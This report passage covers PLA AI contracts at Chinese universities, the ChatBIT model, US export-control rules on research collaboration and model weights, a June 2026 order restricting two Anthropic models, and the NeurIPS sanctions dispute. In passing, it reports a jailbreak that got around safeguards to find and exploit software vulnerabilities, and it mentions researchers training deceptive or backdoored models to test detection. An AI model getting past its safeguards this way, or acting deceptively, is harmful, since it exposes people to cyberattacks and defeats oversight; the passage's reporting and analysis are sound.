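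The contracts that sound most like safety research went to universities outside the Seven Sons. Beijing Jiaotong University won one to analyze uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning and build an environment for verifying it. The CSET team thinks this was probably for testing how robust certain systems are. Tsinghua won one for software to generate adversarial virtual targets for drones, which may help stress-test the drones' targeting. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts, including one for research on controlling a neural network that makes decisions.

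The table compares some of the universities' contract counts with their ratings in ASPI's tracker, both as given by McFaul and colleagues.

| University | AI contracts, 2023–2024 | ASPI risk rating | Example of a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 33 | Very high | Decision system combining people and machines |
| Harbin Engineering University | 10 | Very high | Mission planning for swarms of underwater drones |
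| Nanjing University of Science and Technology | 9 | Very high | Simulation controller for robotic manipulation |
| Tsinghua University | 7 | Very high | Adversarial virtual targets for drones |
| Beijing Jiaotong University | 7 | Medium | Uncertainty analysis for reinforcement learning |
| East China Normal University | 5 | Low | Mapping software for unmanned vehicles |
| Beijing University of Technology | 3 | Not rated | Hardware for navigating drone swarms |

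A university's ASPI rating is thus an imperfect guide to whether it sells AI to the PLA. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, ASPI rated 29 high or very high and 14 medium or low, and its tracker didn't include the other eight. A foreign researcher who avoided only the Seven Sons could end up working at a university that tests military AI.

These public notices are limited evidence. They leave out classified purchases, which probably include the most sensitive work. The CSET team also defined AI broadly enough to include virtual reality and logistics systems. And Harbin Engineering University's contract for underwater drone swarms doesn't show that the researchers who wrote its jailbreak paper had any part in that work.

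### ChatBIT

A military can also use foreign AI without working with anyone abroad. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of AI models that countries build for their own purposes, describes ChatBIT, a Chinese model that its developers adapted from one of Meta's Llama models for military use. The developers used it to analyze public information (open-source intelligence) and to simplify military communication.

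Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so the developers could download one and train it further without an American co-author or a visit to an American laboratory. There was no collaboration, so rules on research collaboration would not have prevented this.

The American company Scale AI similarly built Defense Llama for the US military, training a Llama model on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. *Sovereign Large Language Models* suggests that future versions of ChatBIT may use Alibaba's Qwen instead of Llama. If so, keeping new American models closed would do little to stop this kind of military use.

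ChatBIT is mainly a case about an AI model, but it also matters for alignment research because a model already trained to follow instructions contains much of its developer's alignment work. Qu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard alignment method in which people compare a model's answers, consistently improves helpfulness more than the alternatives they reviewed. Anyone who downloads a model trained this way, including a military, gets that improvement without paying for the human comparisons.

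The NUDT team also built on openly released American models, training Llama-3.2-3B and using Google's ShieldGemma to score how harmless the answers were. These releases helped a military university produce safety research, which it then published for others to use.

### Topics that transfer to military use

Research on robustness in image recognition probably transfers most easily to military use. Aishan Liu and Xianglong Liu, two of the DeepSeek study's Beihang authors, also co-authored a 2021 paper on physical camouflage that misleads image recognition and a 2023 paper on objects that evade X-ray screening for prohibited items. This work has civilian uses, such as improving airport security. But an army that wants to hide its vehicles, or find someone else's, could use the same measurements of what fools a recognition system. The research is very close to what the PLA has requested, which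 is software that can detect camouflaged objects.

Methods for estimating uncertainty and verifying behavior also transfer well to military use, because they depend little on what a system is for. A hospital and a missile unit both want to know when a model is likely to be wrong. The contract with Beijing Jiaotong University is direct evidence that the PLA will pay for such work. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, would be even more valuable, but Qu and colleagues consider it particularly hard for language models.

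Civilian rules about what a chatbot may say work badly in military settings. Companies train models to refuse questions about explosives, but soldiers may need the answers. Defense Llama was trained on military doctrine and the law of armed conflict, which suggests that a military wants models to follow these in place of a civilian company's rules. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark for testing language models' safety in military settings, draws on the Pentagon's Law of War Manual for the same reason. A model could pass a civilian safety test and still give illegal advice about a strike, or fail it by answering a legitimate question about weapons.

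The training methods behind those rules are easier to reuse than the rules. The NUDT paper uses separate models to determine which answers count as harmless and helpful. Someone could keep most of the training procedure but replace those models with ones that reward compliance with military orders. They would still need suitable examples and a reliable way to score answers, and these may be harder to get than the code.

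Safety evaluation methods would also carry over to military systems. A team testing a command system could write hundreds of prompts per category, attack the model and count failures, as in the Beihang evaluation, though the Beihang prompts on discrimination and "core socialist values" would be of little use. Research on detecting deception should transfer too, since an officer who relies on a model's reports needs to know when they are false at least as much as a company does.

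## Does US export-control law forbid working with a listed university?

No, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) restrict what people can send to a university on the Entity List, but they don't forbid working with it. The EAR are the US rules on exporting civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. An American researcher can write an openly published alignment paper with a colleague at Beihang without a license, but may need one to email that colleague private software. Lawyers disagree about whether giving a listed university access to an American AI model counts as sending it something. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took the position that it does.

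A university's compliance officer would normally ask four questions: whether the EAR cover the item or information, who will receive it, what the recipient will use it for, and whether it therefore needs a license. For most academic safety research, the answer to the first question is no, so the officer doesn't need to ask the others.

### Published and fundamental research

The EAR cover physical goods, software and "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. They apply to anything in the United States, to American items abroad and to some foreign products with American content. A British laboratory that forwards American software to Harbin may therefore need an American license.

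Sections 734.7 and 734.8 exempt most open research. Section 734.7 exempts published information and drafts submitted for publication. According to the *Code of Federal Regulations* (2018), authors can send these drafts to "domestic or foreign co-authors, editors, or reviewers", to people doing fundamental research and to the organizers of open conferences. The exceptions are narrow. Some published encryption software remains controlled, and the *Code of Federal Regulations* (2024) adds computer files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun's frame or receiver.

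Section 734.8 of the EAR is the fundamental research exclusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the EAR, publishes the current wording in *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. The section exempts technology or software that comes from fundamental research and "is intended to be published". Fundamental research means scientific, engineering or mathematical work whose results researchers normally publish and share widely in their field, and for which they "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons".

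BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* treat research intended for publication as fundamental even if no journal accepts it. An older official answer in the *Code of Federal Regulations* (2011) applied the same test to doctoral research. A student could send it abroad freely if it was fundamental, but otherwise needed a license or a license exception first.

The definition of fundamental research doesn't depend on who employs or funds the researchers. An alignment paper from a military university can qualify, and so can one that the Pentagon funded.

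### What ends the exclusion

The usual way to lose the exclusion is to sign a contract that lets a sponsor block publication. The results then don't count as "intended to be published" until the restriction expires or the sponsor removes it.

Some reviews before publication don't end the exclusion. A university may briefly delay a paper to protect a patent, and a sponsor may check that the authors haven't accidentally revealed its confidential information. Federal agencies and federally funded research centers may also run their own clearance systems. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is such a center, so a clearance requirement there doesn't by itself end the exclusion.

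Pentagon grants need closer reading because their terms may include restrictions. A general reminder that the government may classify the work doesn't count as one for BIS, but a right to withhold permission to publish does, as does a ban on foreign citizens joining the project. Researchers under such restrictions can't rely on the exclusion until they have satisfied them and are free to publish.

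Researchers also lose the exclusion for a result if they decide to keep it private. This matters at AI companies, where staff often need approval to publish. A company researcher who emails a friend at a listed university a training method that the company hasn't approved for publication can't safely assume that the exclusion applies.

The exclusion also doesn't cover technology or software supplied for the research. If a company lends an academic team its private model for an interpretability study, the team can publish its findings, but the model is still subject to the EAR. A co-author in Harbin could read drafts of the paper but would have no right to a copy of the model.

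### The Entity List

If the EAR do cover an item, the restrictions also depend on who will receive it. Besides the Seven Sons, the Entity List includes NUDT. BIS added it in 2015, saying that the university had used American components to build supercomputers believed to support nuclear explosive activities. A listing applies to a whole institution, so NUDT's language-model researchers have the same status as its supercomputer engineers, even though the reason for the listing has nothing to do with alignment.

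Each entry states which items need a license and how BIS will judge applications. Many entries cover everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary products and software that could go to most other Chinese buyers without a license. Others leave out the least sensitive items. For many entries, BIS presumes it will refuse the application, so the license requirement often works as a ban.

Being listed doesn't freeze a university's assets or stop Americans from talking to its staff, reading its papers or buying from it. Treasury sanctions can restrict much more, and visas and research grants have separate rules.

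A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides who is listed. To list an institution, it needs specific facts suggesting that the institution is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or is at significant risk of becoming involved. Adding a name takes a majority vote, while removing one takes a unanimous vote. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reported that the United States had taken one Chinese entity off the list that November.

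### Companies that listed universities own

Chinese universities also own companies, and whether the list covers them has changed several times. In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to businesses at least half owned by listed entities. BIS suspended the rule for a year that November, after trade talks with China. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then prolonged the suspension through January 10, 2027.

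For now, a robotics company owned by Harbin Institute of Technology is not automatically restricted because of its owner, but an exporter still has to consider whether the company will pass the goods on to the university. If the ownership rule returns, American suppliers will have to investigate who owns their Chinese customers, because the list won't name every company the rule covers. The rule is harder to apply to joint laboratories, since many have no shareholders.

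### Visitors and students

Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign visitor can be a deemed export to the country where the visitor most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. US permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* explains that people can "release" technology by talking, writing or letting someone inspect an item that reveals it. A doctoral student from China could therefore receive an export during a laboratory meeting. But BIS said in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" isn't necessarily a release, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a 2026 blog essay. The deemed-export rule also covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which computers run.

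Suppose a visiting student from Northwestern Polytechnical University helps an American group with an open project on jailbreaks. The fundamental research exclusion should cover the discussions and the code that the group plans to publish. If the student also sees a sponsor's confidential software, the group needs to check whether releasing it to a Chinese citizen requires a license. Taking that software home to Northwestern Polytechnical would be an actual export to a listed university, which has a separate license requirement.

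### Military uses

An export to a university that isn't listed can still require a license because of its intended use. Section 744.21 of the EAR, the military end-user rule, restricts a set of items, including some fairly ordinary computers and software, when the exporter knows, or is aware of a high probability, that they are for a military use or user in China or certain other countries. NUDT and the PLA's Army Engineering University qualify as military users because they are part of the armed forces.

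A civilian university may qualify as a military end user for a particular project. Beijing Jiaotong University, for example, won a PLA contract to analyze uncertainty in reinforcement learning. An American supplier that knew its verification software was for that contract would have to consider the military end-user rule, even if all the university's other work was civilian.

The rules are stricter for military intelligence. Section 744.22 covers every item subject to the EAR when it is for a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 744.6 also restricts how "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and others in the United States) may support such uses. US persons may need a license to perform a service or a contract even if they send no items subject to the EAR.

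The fundamental research exclusion is less helpful to someone who works directly for a military-intelligence organization, because it exempts information and software, while section 744.6 restricts a person's activities. Co-authoring an open paper with a computer scientist at Beihang is very different from tuning an image-recognition system for a PLA intelligence unit, even if both projects use the same published method.

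### Controls on model weights

BIS no longer has a special category for AI model weights. The Biden administration created one, numbered 4E091, in its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 formally removed the category.

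Private weights are still subject to the general rules on technology and software. According to the Harvard Law Review, which cites law professor Alan Rozenshtein, access to the weights themselves is "probably a technology release". Rozenshtein calls weights "the actual technology item itself". An American company that sends private weights to a listed university would therefore probably need a license.

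Published weights are much harder to control. Section 734.7 should exempt them as it does other published software, and anyone can download them without the developer's help, as happened with ChatBIT. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work only at the right "chokepoints". The Constitution may also limit controls on weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include protections for speech anyway.

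### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Most people use an AI model by sending requests to the developer's computers and never receive the model's weights. Until June 2026, BIS generally did not treat this remote use as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

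On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had extra safeguards and was open to the public, while Anthropic limited Mythos to selected customers. The order applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

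The concern was apparently a jailbreak. Mayer Brown, citing press reports, says a US company had told officials about a way around the safeguards that could let users find unknown software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed Anthropic's response to those concerns.

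Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check every user's nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In a statement quoted by AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments but called for a process "grounded in technical facts".

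On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of "trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and access began returning the next day, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company privately that a specific transaction needs a license. A compliance officer can therefore read all the published rules and still miss a restriction on a supplier.

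### Whether access is an export

The legal basis for the order looks weak. Lutnick relied partly on section 744.22, which is about military intelligence in particular countries, but he restricted foreign nationals from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for applying such a control worldwide.

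Lutnick also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Members of Congress asked in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had followed that law's consultation and public notice requirements. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded Commerce's powers.

Commerce's best argument may be distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. If a foreign laboratory can copy much of what a model can do this way, giving it access starts to resemble handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review replies that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though people can reconstruct source code from it with a lot of effort.

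Another possible argument, from Rozenshtein, is that an answer might itself count as technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item, and the user has clearly received the answer. The argument would make more sense for working exploit code than for a summary of alignment papers. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any answers or controlled items.

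Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power now. The administration has also developed but not published a framework for advanced models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) includes among those questions whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

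If ordinary access to an American model is an export, an account for a researcher at Beihang, a listed university, could require a license, even if the researcher used it only to correct English grammar. On the older view, the account would be a service outside the EAR.

### Five cases

Suppose a researcher at an American university works with a listed Chinese university whose entry covers everything subject to the EAR. The project is ordinary civilian research, and neither side works for military intelligence.

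| What the American researcher does | License needed? | How settled is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authors a paper from public data | No | Clear |
| Comments on a draft | Normally no | Mostly clear |
| Sends unpublished code | No if it is meant for open release, otherwise usually yes | Clear at the extremes |
| Shares unreleased model weights | Usually yes | Fairly clear for private models |
| Gives access to a computing cluster | Probably not, for a small amount of computing | Disputed |

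An American can co-author a paper with a listed university without a license if the data are already public and the co-authors intend to publish the results. Section 734.7 also lets them exchange a submitted manuscript. The Beihang-led safety test of DeepSeek's models was this kind of project, so an American could have helped write it up without a license. Licensing problems are more likely to come from sharing other things, such as a loaned workstation or a company's private software.

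**Commenting on a draft.** Section 734.7 mentions sending a manuscript to reviewers but not the comments they send back. This rarely matters, because most comments use public knowledge or are part of research intended for publication. A reviewer can suggest a better baseline or point out a statistical error, but one who explains an employer's secret training method is sharing controlled technology, even in a review comment.

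When sending unpublished code, the researcher's plans matter most. Code that the team intends to release with its paper should fall under the fundamental research exclusion even before release, but a company's internal training software does not.

The hard cases in between are scripts that nobody has decided whether to release, logs from failed experiments, and tools that the group keeps for its next paper. A written release plan would help show what the group intended. Posting the code publicly first and letting the co-author download it is safer still, as long as the group has the right to publish it and has checked the separate encryption rules.

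**Sharing unreleased weights.** A university group that trains a small model for open release has a good argument that the exclusion covers the weights, but a company that intends to keep its weights secret can't make that argument.

Safety researchers sometimes train a model to deceive people or give it a hidden backdoor so that they can test ways of detecting it. They may then keep the weights private because publishing them seems dangerous, but restricting research results brings them under the EAR. A group that shared such a model only with trusted colleagues, including one at a listed university, would probably need a license, but it probably would not need one if it posted the model for anyone to download.

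Under the older BIS opinions, letting a co-author run experiments remotely on an American university's computers is not in itself an export of those computers. The university would still have to keep the co-author away from controlled source code and other people's private weights. The conclusion that remote access is not an export is less certain under the reasoning behind the Anthropic order, which treated remote use as an export.

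The November rule that removed the category for model weights, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), also added a license requirement for advanced AI chips. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to organizations based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS said it wanted to prevent the use of data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

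Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A co-author who borrows eight chips is far below the threshold, though the operator may also have to count other Chinese customers.

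The rule applies when someone exports chips or transfers them within a foreign country, so it doesn't appear to cover computers that an American university keeps in the United States. It could affect an American campus or research partner with a large data center in a country such as Singapore. It is also a little unclear whether the rule covers universities, since BIS refers to "companies" in its summary and to "an entity" in its explanation.

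### Arms-export rules

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are much stricter. They cover weapons, technical data about weapons and "defense services", such as helping foreigners to design or use a weapon. Published information is exempt from the controls on technical data, but a defense service can require approval even if the American uses only public information. The State Department's policy is to refuse approval for China. The ITAR's version of a deemed export also considers every country where the recipient has held citizenship, not only the most recent. These rules are very unlikely to cover an open paper on why chatbots misread instructions, but they would almost certainly cover showing engineers at a listed university how to apply the same work to a missile's targeting software.

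## Can journals and conferences publish authors from sanctioned institutions?

American journals and conferences can publish authors from most of the institutions that people loosely call "sanctioned", including the Seven Sons and NUDT. Those universities are on the Entity List, which doesn't forbid publishing their work. The main exception is for institutions on the US Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, because Americans may have almost no dealings with them. In March 2026 the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, announced a much broader ban. Chinese scientific bodies called a boycott, and the organizers narrowed the rule within four days.

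### Editing as a service

Export controls mostly restrict what Americans send to a listed university, but Treasury sanctions can also restrict the work they do for it. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) blocks the assets of everyone on the SDN list, and Americans generally may not deal with them, according to OFAC's *SDN List*. The ban includes services, even free ones. A referee who suggests a missing experiment, or an editor who rewrites a confusing paragraph, may therefore be providing a service to the author, even without sending any controlled technology.

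The main legal protection for publishers is the Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988. It stops the president from using sanctions to restrict trade in "information or informational materials", such as books and journals. OFAC has interpreted the amendment narrowly, as protecting finished works but not an American's help in creating or improving them.

An academic paper doesn't fit neatly into either category. Submitting a finished manuscript and publishing the final version look like trade in information, but the refereeing and revision in between look more like a service. Conferences also charge registration fees, and taking money from someone on the SDN list is a more obvious violation than reading their paper.

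No court has ruled on whether peer review is a prohibited service, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unsigned online analysis. The closest precedent it identifies is a 2024 settlement in which OFAC accepted that letting a sanctioned person speak at a public conference is not always a service. OFAC set conditions, including that no money change hands and nobody give the speaker technical assistance. The second condition would be hard to meet in peer review, because good referees give detailed technical advice.

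### IEEE's two disputes

In 2003 OFAC told IEEE, an American engineering society that publishes many computing journals, that editing papers from countries under a US embargo required government permission. OFAC reversed this in 2004, as The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* recounts. IEEE could then continue to review and copyedit papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan.

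The reversal covered only routine work. Substantial rewriting or co-authoring with a sanctioned party could still be illegal, according to a summary accompanying Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). An American editor could therefore correct an Iranian author's grammar but might break the law by reorganizing the paper's argument.

Groups of publishers and writers sued, and in December 2004 OFAC issued a broader rule for Cuba, Iran and Sudan. It authorized ordinary publishing activities, including substantive editing and collaboration with authors, without a separate application for each paper. The rule excluded dealings with the three governments, but OFAC did not count universities and research institutes as part of a government. Otherwise, the rule would have excluded the many Iranian scientists who work at state universities.

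Each sanctions program has its own regulations, and the 2004 rule belongs to those on particular countries. OFAC can also list a university individually under a separate program against weapons proliferation, for example because of its missile research. General permission to edit Iranian papers doesn't automatically extend to a university listed this way. A publisher therefore needs to know which program applies to an author's institution as well as which country it is in.

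IEEE's second dispute, in 2019, was about export controls. After the Commerce Department put the Chinese technology company Huawei on the Entity List, IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers. The concern was that sending unpublished research to a Huawei reviewer might count as exporting technology to the company. The Commerce Department then clarified that its rules did not treat peer review as a controlled service, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, and IEEE lifted the limits.

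The two disputes ended similarly. IEEE interpreted an unclear rule cautiously, researchers objected, and the responsible department told IEEE it could go ahead. NeurIPS revised its own rule in 2026 without a new government clarification to rely on.

### The NeurIPS rule of March 2026

The NeurIPS Foundation, a California nonprofit, published its handbook for the 2026 conference on March 23. The handbook stated that US law prohibited providing services, including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions, and added, "we are unable to accept or publish submissions from these institutions". It linked to OFAC's general search tool for sanctions lists.

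Baptista reported for Reuters that earlier NeurIPS restrictions had covered only the SDN list. Reuters had previously noted that the new rule appeared to exclude Huawei, which had sponsored the conference, and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

The organizers defended the rule at first. They said it was "about legal requirements that apply to the NeurIPS Foundation" and that they were seeking legal advice, according to the news article *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026).

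On March 25 the China Computer Federation (CCF), an academic society, asked Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or do any work for it. 詹's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, gives the text of its statement. CCF also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its directory of recommended conferences if the organizers didn't promptly correct the rule. The threat was serious because Chinese universities often use such directories to judge their staff.

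The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a larger, government-affiliated body, went further. Its *Statement* (2026) announced on March 27 that CAST would stop taking applications for money to attend NeurIPS and would no longer accept NeurIPS 2026 papers as "representative achievements" in applications for its own projects.

Two Tencent researchers also turned down senior roles at the conference, according to Caixin's summary. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review papers despite having no connection to a listed institution or a sanctioned country.

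NeurIPS apologized later on March 27. In a statement still on the conference's website, the organizers blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. They had linked to a tool that covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than NeurIPS had to follow (NeurIPS, 2026). They replaced the link and limited the ban to those on the SDN list.

Chinese pressure probably sped up the change. The organizers had first defended the rule, then apologized two days after CCF's call and hours after CAST's announcement. But they had made a clear legal mistake, and researchers outside China were also complaining about it. The organizers might have corrected it without Chinese pressure, though perhaps not in the same week.

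NeurIPS had good reason to worry about losing Chinese authors and reviewers. China overtook the United States in papers presented at the 2025 conference, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an analysis cited in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* puts mainland institutions at only 12% to 15% of accepted papers, which is hard to square with a lead over the United States. It also reports that the 2025 conference needed more than 20,000 reviewers. A conference can make up for lost authors by accepting a larger fraction of the remaining papers, but losing reviewers means more work for those who stay.

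### The database behind the link

News reports disagreed about which institutions the March rule covered. According to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, the linked database included the Entity List. Yicai Global (2026) also wrote that NeurIPS had excluded institutions on that list. But another Yicai article, Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026), described the rule as a ban on institutions on the SDN list, which it said included about 873 Chinese entities.

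According to OFAC, its tool searches the SDN list and a consolidated collection of its other sanctions lists, including one of Chinese military companies. The Commerce Department's Entity List isn't in that collection, and OFAC's search page, *Sanctions List Search*, also limits the tool's coverage to lists that OFAC administers. Beihang's place on the Entity List would therefore not have produced a match.

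Huawei and SMIC were in the database because OFAC has them on its list of companies in China's "military-industrial complex". That listing bans Americans from trading the companies' publicly listed securities, but not from reviewing their employees' papers. Caixin's AI-generated summary wrongly put both companies on the SDN list.

| List | Department | Main effect | In the linked database? | Does NeurIPS now refuse papers? |
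|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDN list | Treasury | Blocks assets and bans nearly all dealings | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese military-industrial companies | Treasury | Bans trading in their securities | Yes | No |
| Entity List | Commerce | Requires licenses for controlled exports | No | No |

Still, researchers at the Seven Sons had reason to be alarmed, because the handbook referred to "sanctions and trade restrictions" without defining a sanctioned institution. Someone at Harbin Institute of Technology who read the text without trying the search tool could easily have concluded that the ban applied to them. It also wasn't clear how the organizers would have treated a university that wasn't in the database but was restricted under other US rules.

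### After the apology

CAST kept its measures in place after the apology, and The Wire China reported in April that they still applied. Neither CAST nor CCF appears to have announced a formal end to its measures since then.

CAST's statement says it will disregard NeurIPS papers only when assessing applications for projects that CAST funds. The Wire China described the measure more broadly, as applying whenever CAST assessed scientists' work. The statement also promises to recognize a paper's academic influence if the relevant Chinese society has evaluated it fairly. A researcher with other funding could still submit to NeurIPS, although an employer might not have understood that the measure was limited to CAST's projects.

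CCF had threatened to drop NeurIPS only if the organizers failed to fix the rule, and the March 27 change may have satisfied it. *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, an unofficial copy of CCF's recommendations on a Shanghai Jiao Tong University website, gives NeurIPS the top rank, but the copy is undated and may be older than the dispute.

The boycott probably discouraged some authors. Papers were due in early May, more than five weeks after the apology. A Chinese scientist who had held a senior reviewing role at NeurIPS told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because co-authors at other institutions faced different pressures.

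Chinese institutions still took part in the December conference. Tie-Yan Liu, head of the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy, was on the program as an invited speaker in Sydney. The Chinese news article *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (网易, 2026) describes Liu as the first serving scholar from a mainland university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue. A Peking University researcher was one of the tutorial chairs.

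Researchers at the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data and the University of Southern California also wrote one of the runners-up for best paper, according to 网易's *刚刚，NeurIPS 2026最佳论文出炉！* (2026). The paper is about the theory of data compression and prediction. So an American co-author and a Chinese institution could share one of the conference's top honors nine months after the boycott began.

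These examples rule out a complete boycott, but they don't show how many people stayed away. That would take a count of Chinese submissions in 2025 and 2026, which NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published. IJCAI, another international AI conference, gives some reason to think the effect was small. CCF had lowered its rating of IJCAI, but this didn't reduce Chinese submissions in 2026, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. But a lower rating is a milder measure than a boycott and doesn't carry the same political message.

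### The institutions that NeurIPS still excludes

NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* page currently bars anyone on the SDN list and any person or institution that NeurIPS "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". Institutions in OFAC's "Non-SDN" category may submit papers. The page wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

China's defense-linked universities are mostly unaffected. No Chinese university was publicly on the SDN list in late March 2026, according to Caixin's summary. That summary isn't a strong source, because it wrongly included Huawei, but an error of over-inclusion makes it less likely that it omitted a university. The NUDT team had also presented its training method at AAAI-26, another American conference, without any apparent legal difficulty.

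The SDN list does include defense-linked universities from other countries. In 2012 the Treasury added Iran's Malek Ashtar University of Technology, which is part of the defense ministry, and Imam Hossein University, which the Revolutionary Guards run. In 2022 the US government added the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology, a Moscow university that MIT helped found about a decade earlier. The State Department cited its work with Russian defense companies.

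Two researchers with similar employers can therefore face opposite rules. A computer scientist at NUDT, which belongs to the Chinese military, can submit an alignment paper to NeurIPS, while one at Imam Hossein University can't. The American sanctions on each university determine this, regardless of the paper's content. An author at an Iranian university that isn't on the SDN list can normally submit too, because the 2004 rule covers most universities.

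The word "affiliated" could extend the ban to people who mainly work somewhere else. NeurIPS requires authors to keep their affiliations up to date in OpenReview, the website it uses for peer review. These include part-time consulting and sabbaticals, though the stated purpose is to identify conflicts of interest (NeurIPS, 2026). If a professor at a French university also worked one day a week at Skolkovo, the organizers could reasonably treat the professor as affiliated with an SDN, and the professor's co-authors could then lose their paper as well.

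NeurIPS claims its policy is consistent with those of IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large computing society. This is plausible, since both are American organizations and OFAC's rules bind them too. ACM would also have a lot to lose from a broader ban on Chinese institutions, since 40% of the 40,000 articles it published in 2025 had corresponding authors in China, according to The Wire China.

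### Legal caution and over-compliance

NeurIPS had some reason to be cautious. OFAC can fine an organization that breaks its rules by accident, and it warns on its search page that using the tool doesn't limit anyone's liability. The conference received more than 21,500 submissions in 2025, most of them with several authors, and volunteers can't investigate every author's employer. Linking to a government search tool probably looked like the safest option.

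It was a poor way to reduce the risk, though. Most of the legal risk comes from the SDN list, and the restriction on trading Huawei's securities has nothing to do with peer review. On its search page, OFAC strongly recommends that users check the code next to each result, because the code indicates how to treat a match. The handbook referred authors to the search tool but treated every sanctioned institution alike. The charge of over-compliance is therefore fair for the March version, and the organizers admitted it.

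The current version is easier to defend, but it may still be stricter than the law requires. A conference could argue that the Berman Amendment allows it to publish a finished manuscript from an SDN if it doesn't edit the manuscript. Publishing without editing would be hard at NeurIPS, where peer review is the main reason to submit. The argument might work better for a website that posts papers without reviewing them. Few organizations would want to test it in court over a handful of papers.

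NeurIPS could also ask OFAC for guidance or a license. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the handbook should have made clear whether the organizers had done so. IEEE's experience suggests that asking can work. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* points out that the present rule rests on the foundation's own reading of the law, so a change in enforcement could lead the foundation to widen the ban again. But an unfavorable answer from OFAC would be worse for authors than the current ambiguity, because NeurIPS would have to follow it.

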